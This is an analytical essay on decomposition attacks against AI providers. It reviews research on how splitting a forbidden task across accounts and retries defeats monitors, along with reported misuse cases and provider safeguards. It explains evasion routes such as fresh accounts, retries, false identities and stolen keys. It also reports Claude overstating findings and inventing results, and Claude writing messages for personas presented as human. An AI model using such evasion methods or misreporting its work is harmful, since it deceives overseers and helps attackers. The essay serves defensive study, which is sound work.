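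If the same holds for all 91 tasks, the provider blocks 91 of the 11,393 matched benign requests, or 0.8 percent, and no attack succeeds. The requests are the same as before, so the difference between 0.8 and 17.5 percent comes entirely from which accounts send them.

Real services presumably fall somewhere in between. Sun and colleagues assigned the benign requests to accounts at random, under rules that kept any honest user from collecting a whole task. With a 1 percent budget, the median attack success rate across these arrangements was 80 percent, and the middle 90 percent of arrangements ranged from 36 to 91 percent. The researchers don't claim that any of these arrangements resembles a real provider's customers. A provider could check its own logs to find out how often established accounts ask for each kind of help.

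### Why repeated attempts erode protection

A rule that blocks newcomers once stops only attackers who give up after one refusal. If each attempt at a piece gets through with probability a, and the attacker can make R attempts, the chance of getting the piece is:

1 − (1 − a)^R

Suppose a monitor blocks half of all attempts and the task has four pieces:

| Attempts per piece | Chance of getting one piece | Chance of getting all four |
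| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 6% |
| 2 | 75% | 32% |
| 5 | 97% | 88% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.6% |

With enough attempts, an attacker is nearly certain to succeed unless the provider refuses at least one piece every time (a = 0). But then the provider also refuses every honest user who needs that piece.

The formula treats each attempt as a new draw, but a provider could instead decide once, for the whole of an attack, whether to block battery questions. If it blocks them, the attacker gains nothing by trying again. But honest users also retry, and the provider blocks them again. How much this weakens protection depends on what counts as a false block. If every refused request counts, a 1 percent allowance for false blocks gives less protection as people retry. In the favourable case with recognisable accounts, attack success rises from zero after one attempt to 37 percent after two and 92 percent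 after sixteen. If a user who never gets an answer counts only once, the limit for an ideal provider facing fresh accounts doesn't change with the number of attempts.

So for the ideal provider, part of the damage from retries comes from how success is counted. Retries did more serious damage to the monitors that Sun and colleagues tested. In a trial meant to check that the benchmark could show a defence working, two of them held average attack success to 8.75 percent and zero on the first attempt, but after a single retry it was about 99 percent against both. In a separate simulation with simplified defences, attackers who adapted to the service's decisions had a median success rate of 99.4 percent, compared with 47.2 percent for those who never changed their approach. The provider can't learn from those decisions in the same way, because it can't tell from a block whether it stopped an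 attacker or a customer.

### Ten policies on 91 tasks

To see how close practical monitors come to the limit, Sun and colleagues generated 500 programming tasks with an unauthorised purpose and ran them only in a closed test environment. They used nine for development, and two commercial models refused all of the other 491. A task qualified only if the attacker's local model, a 35-billion-parameter open-weight model with its refusals removed, failed at it alone but succeeded by splitting it and combining the service's answers. Of the 491 tasks, 262 qualified, and 91 of those had at least ten matched benign requests for every piece.

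To make the matched benign requests, the researchers had models rewrite each sub-request for a harmless setting. They varied the language, organisation and style, and kept a version only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the original. In repeated runs, they changed which of the equivalent requests belonged to the attacker without changing anything the monitor could see.

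The researchers allowed each policy to block at most 1 percent of matched benign requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated requests, most of which came from real conversations with ChatGPT. They set each policy's thresholds on one group of task families and tested it on two others. The "main" families resembled those used to train and tune the defences, while the "unseen" group consisted of eleven families that had not been used to develop the defences. The table gives percentages for one attempt.

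| Policy | Attack success, main | Matched benign blocked, main | Attack success, unseen | Matched benign blocked, unseen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Word-pattern classifier | 94.6 | 1.3 | 100 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian, a guard model | 100 | 0 | 99.0 | 0.3 |
| TwinGate | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Judge with a running summary | 97.6 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 64.7 |
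| Judge with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4 | 1.4 | 48.6 | 19.0 |
| Judge with a record of neutral summaries | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Matching to known pieces | 93.9 | 1.4 | 83.5 | 4.6 |
| Perfect table of pieces, all accounts together | 0 | 22.3 | 0 | 25.5 |

On the unseen families, every policy that stayed within both caps let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed. The policies that stopped more attacks blocked far too many honest requests. A further test allowed retries and had more than eleven matched benign requests for each attack request. In that test, the policies within the caps let at least 99 percent of attacks succeed on one attempt, and 100 percent after two.

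Attacks succeeded less often when few honest users wanted the same help. With one matched benign request per attack request, the judge with a running summary limited attack success to 40 percent after one attempt while staying within the caps. Success rose to 84 percent with five attempts.

Poorly chosen thresholds explain some of the failures. When Sun and colleagues adjusted the thresholds on the unseen families, which a real provider couldn't do in advance, the best policy within the 1 percent cap still let 96 percent of attacks succeed. Attack success fell to 60 percent when the policy could block 10 percent of matched benign requests, and to zero only when it could block 65 percent. They did not adjust the thresholds for TwinGate or the clustering monitor.

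The monitors' main difficulty was telling the attacker's requests from matched benign ones. Five of the eight practical monitors ranked requests for a piece above unrelated requests with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. But at most threshold settings on the unseen families, they blocked the attacker's requests only slightly more often than the matched benign ones.

The same problem occurs with the perfect table, which makes no recognition errors. When the provider used the table to keep one record for all accounts, it stopped every attack but also blocked more than a fifth of the matched benign requests. When it kept a separate record for each group of accounts it could link, it blocked none of those benign requests but stopped no attacks that used fresh accounts. A monitor that also knew who was combining the answers would stop every attack without blocking any benign requests.

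### What the adaptations removed

The two earlier systems that look weakest in the table, TwinGate and the clustering monitor, were tested under conditions they weren't built for. Sun and colleagues gave every policy the same evidence so they could compare them: requests and account data, but no answers or record of tool use. The original clustering monitor, described in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, reads an agent's whole transcript, so it can detect suspicious actions as well as suspicious requests.

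The adapted version also had a much weaker judge. All four policies that relied on a judge used the same 2-billion-parameter model, because a 35-billion-parameter one was too expensive. The judge read at most the first 400 characters of the current request. Every matched benign request opened with the same stock phrase and a long background passage, so in 2,488 of 2,491 test cases the judge never reached the question. After the researchers removed that passage, the clustering monitor's judge gave 2,529 of 2,533 requests exactly the same score, so the results provide little evidence about how well clustering works.

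TwinGate had similar trouble. The set-up cut each request to its first 64 tokens, although the typical request ran to more than 1,300. With a longer input, TwinGate recognised the pieces better, but it still matched almost every request near-perfectly to an earlier one, so no threshold could separate the pieces from other requests within the caps. Sun and colleagues had originally trained TwinGate on pieces of tasks from general safety benchmarks, which are very different from detailed programming requests.

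The table is therefore poor evidence that these two designs fail in general. The theorems don't depend on it, and neither does the result for the perfect table, which needs no judge.

### How far the limit reaches

The experiment's most important assumption is that wording can't reveal which request is the attacker's. Sun and colleagues ensured this by moving the attacker's role among equivalent requests. That is a fair way to test the theory, but it can't show whether real attackers are as hard to distinguish. A small check suggests they might be, since three of the monitors rated requests written by the attacker's own model as less suspicious than those written by the service the researchers used for rewriting. But the benign versions still came from models, not from people with their own reasons for asking.

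The result also depends on the choice of tasks. The researchers kept only tasks in which every piece had at least ten matched benign requests. All of those requests were constructed, so the experiment doesn't show how many real users want the pieces. If nobody else asks for one of the pieces, the provider can block it without refusing any benign requests, and the limit no longer applies. This may well be true of some specialised steps in biology or chemistry, while ordinary programming help is about the worst case for a provider.

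A 100 percent success rate also applies only to tasks that Sun and colleagues already knew the attacker could complete by splitting them. With no defence in place, splitting worked from start to finish on 53 percent of the 491 tasks they screened. Programming suits the attacker too, because tests can immediately show whether each piece is right.

The tasks in the formula share no pieces. If they did, blocking one piece could disrupt several tasks. When Sun and colleagues let 80 percent of the pieces overlap, the percentage needed for full protection fell from 17.5 to 13.4, still far above a 1 percent cap.

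Whether blocking these benign requests is acceptable depends on which users the provider counts. In one of the replays, only 0.061 percent of benign requests asked for a protected piece. Blocking a quarter of those with the perfect table would affect about 0.016 percent of all benign requests, which a provider that looked only at the overall rate might find acceptable. Sun and colleagues instead report the rate among matched benign requests, because adding unrelated traffic lowers the overall rate without helping the people who need that kind of answer. I think a provider should look at both rates. Refusing a quarter of the few people who ask may be justified for a rare and very dangerous capability, but it would be hard to defend for everyday security work.

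### Why other monitors did better

These results and those of the monitors that caught most split tasks can both be true. TwinGate, for example, caught most of them without any account data and with few false blocks, but few of the harmless requests in its test asked for the same help as an attacker. A monitor that blocks anything close to a known harmful purpose may block very few legitimate users overall and still block many of those who ask for one of the pieces.

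The clustering monitor was also tested on attacks that were easier to detect. A standard monitor caught more than half of them, so they often left suspicious traces in single conversations. In the unlinkable setting, however, every piece should pass a stateless filter.

Other successes, including TurnGate's and the account buffer's, come from traffic the provider can link. When red-teamers split hacking tasks within one conversation, the monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* caught them in all 29 sessions.

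*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) finds a similar limit for a different kind of misuse, in which people collect a model's answers through many accounts to train a copy of it. A monitor can spot such a campaign only if the campaign's accounts stand out more than the most distinctive group of ordinary users that week, such as a class of students with the same homework. If a group of honest users that looks exactly like the campaign appears in half of all weeks, a monitor allowed false alarms in 1 percent of weeks can catch the campaign at most 2 percent of the time.

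Monitoring worked when campaigns stood out. Khilar's detectors caught simple campaigns in 86 to 100 percent of weeks not used to design them, with false alarms in about 2 percent. But the 50 colluding accounts made up at least 14 percent of the accounts in each test, and no detector was usable when the share was 2.5 percent or less. The simulated campaigns also sent about 1,640 requests a week, whereas a split programming task needs about four, which leaves far less of a pattern to find.

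### What escapes the limit

If identity checks reliably tied every request to the person who made it, the provider could keep one record per person and distinguish one person using several accounts from several unrelated users. But two people could still pool their answers, and the person using an account isn't always its owner. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who used a stolen access key for about three weeks.

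When a campaign is large, linking some of its accounts can help find most of the rest. Given 30 percent of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found 96 to 100 percent of the full set, though under favourable conditions that included knowing the total number of accounts. A task split across three or four accounts provides much less data to work with.

Charging for new accounts, or making people wait for them, limits how many new identities an attacker can use and how often they can retry. But the fee would have to be high to stop a single task. In the test on unseen families, an attacker facing no defence needed about three and a half accounts per task on average, so a fee of $20 per account would add only about $70. The same fee would cost someone running thousands of accounts far more, but honest new users would have to pay it too.

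Scoped permissions limit what each account can ask for. A repair shop might get detailed help with batteries but not with motors, so the robot builder would need accounts approved for several kinds of work. Someone has to check those approvals, and people whose work crosses the boundaries will run into refusals.

Khilar proposes that providers gather evidence by slowing down a suspicious group of accounts at random times and checking whether the group's work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this test caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also raised a false alarm in 82 to 98 percent of runs with a harmless team that had backup accounts. The slowdowns would also inconvenience honest users.

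Control over execution helps most when an agent does the work inside a system that someone can inspect. Ten booking requests from ten accounts may look unrelated, but the office calendar shows that one team holds all ten meeting rooms. A rule that checks the calendar before confirming the last booking works without identifying who sent the requests. No similar check is available for the robot builder, who takes the answers out of the system and combines them in a notebook.

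## Documented misuse and what providers do about it

Police and AI companies have reported many cases of people using AI models to plan or commit crimes, but few are clear decomposition attacks. Someone who asks a model several questions while planning a crime hasn't necessarily split up a task to get around a refusal.

### The Las Vegas explosion

On 1 January 2025, a Tesla Cybertruck exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Matthew Livelsberger, the US Army soldier who had rented it, fatally shot himself just before the blast, which slightly injured seven people. Police later found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025). TechSpot reports that he asked a series of questions over about an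 hour in the days before the explosion.

The questions in the Cybertruck explosion case look like ordinary information-seeking. The Associated Press mentions no refused request and no attempt to disguise one. The questions also seem to have been more revealing than well-split ones would be, since the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* (2025) describes them as being about how to acquire and use explosive materials.

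People disagree about how much the answers helped. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said this was the first case he knew of in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given information already available on the internet and had warned against harmful or illegal activities. Both statements appear in The Star's *Las Vegas Cybertruck suspect used ChatGPT to plan blast, police say* (2025). If OpenAI is right, ChatGPT offered little beyond what a search engine would have, except that it saved time.

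The questions were discovered only during the police investigation. If Livelsberger asked them all from one account, a monitor that read the whole hour of questions together would have had all the information needed for detection, without linking any accounts.

### Fraudulent job applications

OpenAI's *Deceptive Employment Scheme*, a case study from its June 2025 threat report, describes people who used ChatGPT to apply for remote technology jobs under invented identities. The organisers generated résumés to match particular job advertisements, while others, probably contractors, got help with application questions, coding tests and live interviews. Some also asked how to make a company laptop appear to be in the right country. The behaviour resembled publicly reported schemes linked to North Korea, although OpenAI couldn't determine where the people were.

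The scheme consisted of many small requests, but it probably wasn't a decomposition attack. The group divided the work among its members as any business might, and the case study doesn't describe anyone splitting a task to get around a refusal. Most of the requests also resembled ones that honest applicants make every day, such as asking for help with résumés and interviews. The scheme is easier to notice from an account that produces résumés for many different people than from a single résumé.

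OpenAI says it can't assess whether the applications succeeded, and it doesn't explain in the case study what first drew its attention. It does say that using AI at every step exposed more of the operation. A decomposition attack splits a task to hide its purpose, but people who bring every piece to the same provider give its investigators more evidence.

OpenAI had banned accounts for similar job fraud in February 2025, and Anthropic reported a fraudulent North Korean employment scheme that August. Banning one group's accounts evidently didn't end this kind of fraud, and a single company sees only part of it.

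### The espionage campaign

The spying operation that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was structured much more like a decomposition attack. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. The group's software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks, then gave these to other instances of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The software kept track of the attack and combined results from different sessions.

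But the group's operators also lied about who they were, claiming to work for security companies that were testing their clients' defences. Checking whether a set of passwords works is a normal part of such a test, but it is a crime without permission. Some of the tasks may have looked legitimate only because of this lie, which is closer to a jailbreak than to decomposition. Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks Claude would have accepted without the lie, so the case can't show how much the splitting contributed.

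Based on the volume and speed of the requests, Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the group's tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next stage. However, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented results, including passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. The report doesn't include the logs that outsiders would need to verify the estimate.

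The attack was eventually detected because it was sustained. At its peak, it sent thousands of requests, several per second, which made it far easier to notice than a small task split into separate requests.

### Malware assembled from parts

A less famous case from 2025 fits the definition better. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking operator with apparent links to criminal groups who used several ChatGPT accounts to develop malware. ChatGPT refused direct requests for it. The operator mostly asked for separate pieces of code instead. OpenAI thinks the operator probably assembled these outside ChatGPT, but it couldn't verify what happened there.

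Some of the pieces look harmful on their own, although OpenAI says they weren't inherently malicious. They included code for extracting saved passwords from browsers and for hiding programs from antivirus software. A careful filter might have stopped several of them by checking each request on its own. The operator also kept working on the same code across conversations from a small number of accounts, so OpenAI had a good chance of linking the requests.

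OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the operator capabilities they couldn't have got from public sources. By this standard the uplift was close to zero, but the standard doesn't count the time the models may have saved. Someone who keeps returning to a model to fix the same program presumably finds it useful.

### Split work in 2026

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes two groups that deliberately split up their work. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) dates the report's release to 10 September.

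One operator, based in Iran, built tools for spying on people in the country, using free accounts belonging to 16 one-person organisations. The operator broke the projects into web-development requests that were individually benign. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests, but Anthropic's safeguards were less consistent when the operator divided the work among later, smaller sessions. The laboratory experiments would lead us to expect this, but Anthropic doesn't give a refusal rate for the divided work, so we can't compare the size of the effect.

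The other group, in northern Yemen, used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. It hid what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions so that no single session revealed the full purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, but the test apparently failed, and the group returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group put a working weapon into use. The group already had expertise and hardware, which fits the earlier point that splitting a task is most useful to people who know what to ask for.

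A harmful task can also consist of harmless-looking requests without anyone having split it deliberately. A buyer at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft requests for quotes, apparently to get goods to Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. Anthropic says such activity is hard to identify because each request seems mundane. But the same person also had Claude write briefings that openly described the plan to evade the controls. A reviewer who read the whole account could therefore find the plan, which a filter checking only a request for a quote would have missed.

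The harm was even harder to see in a network of more than 20 dating apps, where Claude wrote messages for invented people while the company behind the apps told customers they were talking to humans. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 of these personas exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions looked like an ordinary role-playing game, and no single exchange revealed how the company made money or deceived people. Reading requests and answers together wouldn't have exposed the deception, because they didn't show what the apps told their customers.

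### Why nobody knows how common the attacks are

These cases don't show how often people split tasks to avoid refusals. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel activity, not typical misuse. Companies also have strong reasons to publicise cases they stopped, and they can't publish those they never noticed.

The available totals are little help in estimating how common decomposition attacks are. OpenAI says in its October 2025 update, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks since February 2024. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Neither figure counts decomposition attacks specifically. To calculate a rate, we would also need to know how many accounts the companies had and how much misuse they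 missed.

Better detection could raise both totals even if misuse stayed the same. A careful attacker who sends four ordinary programming requests and leaves would probably appear in neither total, so the published cases likely overrepresent people who sent many requests, stayed a long time or revealed what they were doing.

### What the published safeguards judge

The companies' documents describe safeguards at several levels. In the table, "company's account" means the evidence comes from the company that runs the safeguard, and its document reports no independent test.

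| Unit judged | Published safeguard | Date of document | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One message | ChatGPT's refusals of openly malicious requests | October 2025 | Company's account, which also says that separate pieces of code got through |
| One exchange | Anthropic's classifier that reads a request and its answer together | 2026 | Red-teamers tested it for the company, but on jailbreaks |
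| One conversation | The same classifier, which can also consider earlier turns | 2026 | No results for split tasks |
| One account | OpenAI's reviews of patterns of behaviour | October 2025 | Company's account |
| One account | Anthropic's identity checks after signs of abuse | September 2026 | Company's account |
| A group of accounts | Anthropic's early-detection prototypes and new techniques for investigating distributed hacking | November 2025 | No results published with the announcement |
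| A group of accounts | Anthropic's use of metadata to trace resold access to an organisation | September 2026 | Company's account |

The best public evidence concerns single exchanges, but detecting decomposition attacks mostly requires a provider to judge accounts or groups of accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) says that the company focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. This is the right approach for split tasks, but the description doesn't show how many attackers the company finds or how many innocent people it flags. Companies may be withholding details because attackers would read them too, but an outside auditor could measure error rates without publishing the detection rules.

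Anthropic's investigations of resold access give some idea of how a provider can judge accounts as a group. According to the September report, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days. It spread them across 5,380 fraudulent accounts, so each account averaged fewer than six requests a day. No monitor could identify an account as suspicious from that volume alone. Anthropic looks at metadata, which is information about an account and its traffic rather than the text of its requests. It then tries to trace the accounts to one organisation instead of banning them individually.

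These accusations come from a competitor and concern copying a model, not splitting a forbidden task. They also involve far more accounts than splitting a task requires.

### From a flag to a ban

Some investigations start with a tip rather than a detector. Anthropic found a Russian influence operation in the Central African Republic after investigators outside the company alerted it. In another case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military institute, would have altered a virus in ways that could make it more dangerous. Because of both the military setting and the risk, Anthropic investigated further and found a platform that gave dozens of researchers access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

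Blocking a message can help the provider even if the attacker rewords it and continues, because the block gives reviewers a reason to look at the rest of the account. Reviewers have time to consider evidence that a classifier couldn't process in a fraction of a second.

The disadvantage is that the model has usually answered many requests before the review ends. In the espionage case, Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. The Yemeni group was still able to ask Claude about its rocket test after the test failed.

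A ban also can't undo help the model has already provided. The Yemeni group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude. In Mali, a consultant used Claude to help build a surveillance platform designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't affect the platform, which runs on local computers with a local model.

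Bans work better when the provider can find the replacement accounts. The people who ran the platform for virus researchers regained access within days. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities, and of quickly moving to a second pool of accounts when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic says it has since strengthened the classifiers that detect copying.

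Bans are even harder when attackers use stolen keys. One French-speaking hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. An account monitor would have received the hacker's requests mixed with those of an innocent business, and blocking the key would have interrupted that business too.

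### Verified access for sensitive work

A provider can offer ordinary users a restricted model and give fuller access to people whose identity and work it has checked. Anthropic proposes this for biology in the September report and calls it a trusted access programme. It argues that a classifier can't reliably tell what someone intends to do with highly technical information, and so can't allow all beneficial research while stopping all harmful research.

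The company bases this partly on two projects that redesigned venoms and toxins by computer. Both researchers described mainly medical goals, and one was looking for new painkillers, but some of the work could also help someone create a poison. The biology classifier let most of this work through by design, because it was meant to keep novices from making known biological weapons. A stricter classifier would have stopped these researchers, along with others who were developing medicines.

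Anthropic has made that trade-off on some newer models. It says its safeguards on Claude Fable 5 restrict a wide range of biology questions that have both beneficial and harmful uses. One researcher planning bird flu experiments spent weeks using two of Anthropic's least capable models because classifiers on the stronger ones blocked the work. Anthropic estimates that the researcher got mostly clerical help as a result. Limiting the help was useful if the research was dangerous, but otherwise it hindered legitimate work. The company says it isn't accusing the scientists in its report of intending harm.

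With verification, a provider doesn't have to guess who is asking, but it must decide which institutions to trust. Small companies and independent researchers may struggle to qualify, and people in countries where the service isn't available can't qualify at all. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

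Honest users can also contribute to a harmful project without knowing it. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. Most of its thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive work. The programme's leaders had in effect split the task among these researchers and kept the purpose to themselves. A provider could correctly verify every one of those scientists and still not know how someone else would use their results.

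Identity checks have technical weaknesses too. One criminal group in the report obtained verified accounts on other companies' websites by tricking people into completing genuine identity checks and then taking over their sessions. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone has defeated its own checks this way.

### Work spread over several companies

Some operations already use several providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that threat actors may use different models at different points in their work. The company behind the dating apps, for example, used Claude for conversations, another developer's model to suggest replies for paid workers, and a third model for images.

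Attackers can use refusals to work out which requests to send to another model. The platform for virus researchers automatically sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic's classifier worked as intended, but the refusal stopped the research only if the other model also declined.

Companies share their findings to try to reconstruct such operations. OpenAI gave industry partners "relevant indicators" from the malware case, and Anthropic sent its findings on the dating apps to the developers of the other models. Such indicators can include web domains and network addresses that an operation used. Another company can search for them in its own records without receiving the users' conversations.

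This sharing helps once someone has identified an operation. It wouldn't help much with a robot builder who asks one company about motors and another about batteries, because neither company would have a reason to send out a warning. To link those questions before answering them, the companies would have to pool information about ordinary customers' requests. Many users would reasonably object to that, and the pooled data would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

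Many people can also share a single account. Anthropic found that one account belonged to a reseller serving more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One customer used Claude for about an hour to draft a full grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. A monitor that treated the account as one person could easily have classified the customers' unrelated questions as parts of a single plan.

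An outside company may know even less about where requests come from. Anthropic says that Moonshot and another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, passed customers' requests to Claude while the customers thought they were using those companies' own models. If so, Anthropic received text from people who hadn't chosen its service and couldn't have known that it might read their requests.

### Privacy and data that nobody keeps

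A provider needs stored data to link requests made over days or weeks, but some business services offer zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of a customer's requests. A law firm or a hospital may need this to protect its clients or patients. A classifier can still check each request as it arrives, but reviewers can't read it later.

The virus researchers' platform used such a service to hide its content, but its developers also used ordinary accounts outside the service to build their software. They discussed their customers and the safety classifiers in those accounts, which probably helped Anthropic understand what the platform was for. If they had done all their work inside the zero-retention service, investigators would have had much less to find.

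Anthropic concludes that safe access to sensitive biology will require providers to retain some data and have information about accounts and institutions. These requirements don't have to apply to everyone. A provider could keep records only for the most sensitive subjects, or ask customers who want zero retention to accept more restrictions on those subjects. But it would then have no record of the harmless-looking questions in a split task.

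Storing more conversations would also give companies and governments more to read. Anthropic's September report describes state security services that used Claude to monitor dissidents, religious leaders and ethnic minorities. A provider that can reconstruct a hidden weapons project from scattered conversations could use the same methods to reconstruct an activist's plans. The risk depends on who can search the records, for what purposes and for how long, so a retention rule should limit access as well as set an expiry date.

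### Models that no provider monitors

None of these safeguards work on an open-weight model that someone runs on their own computer. Because no company receives the requests, no company can block them, record them or ban the user. Schneier (2025) predicted in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI* that malicious users would run their models locally within a year, and that reports like OpenAI's would no longer offer the same view of those users' activity.

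Not all malicious operators have switched to local models. OpenAI and Anthropic both found new operations in 2026, some of them by state-backed groups. But operators already use local models in several cases. The Malian surveillance platform runs on one, and a Chinese defence researcher connected a self-hosted model to targeting software that Claude had helped to build. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) says China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises running Chinese open-weight models locally.

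Stricter monitoring could encourage more people to switch to local models. How much this harms safety depends on how good those models are. If a local model can do the same work, the main effect of blocking a request is that the provider can no longer see what the attacker is doing, but if the local model is much worse, blocking still makes the attacker's project slower or less likely to succeed.

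Attackers' behaviour suggests that monitored models still offer some advantage. Many of the people in Anthropic's report used false identities, resellers or stolen keys to reach Claude when they could have downloaded another model for free. They may have wanted a more capable model, or one that didn't require expensive hardware. OpenAI says it can't determine why the Chinese influence operators in its June 2026 report chose ChatGPT over a Chinese model.
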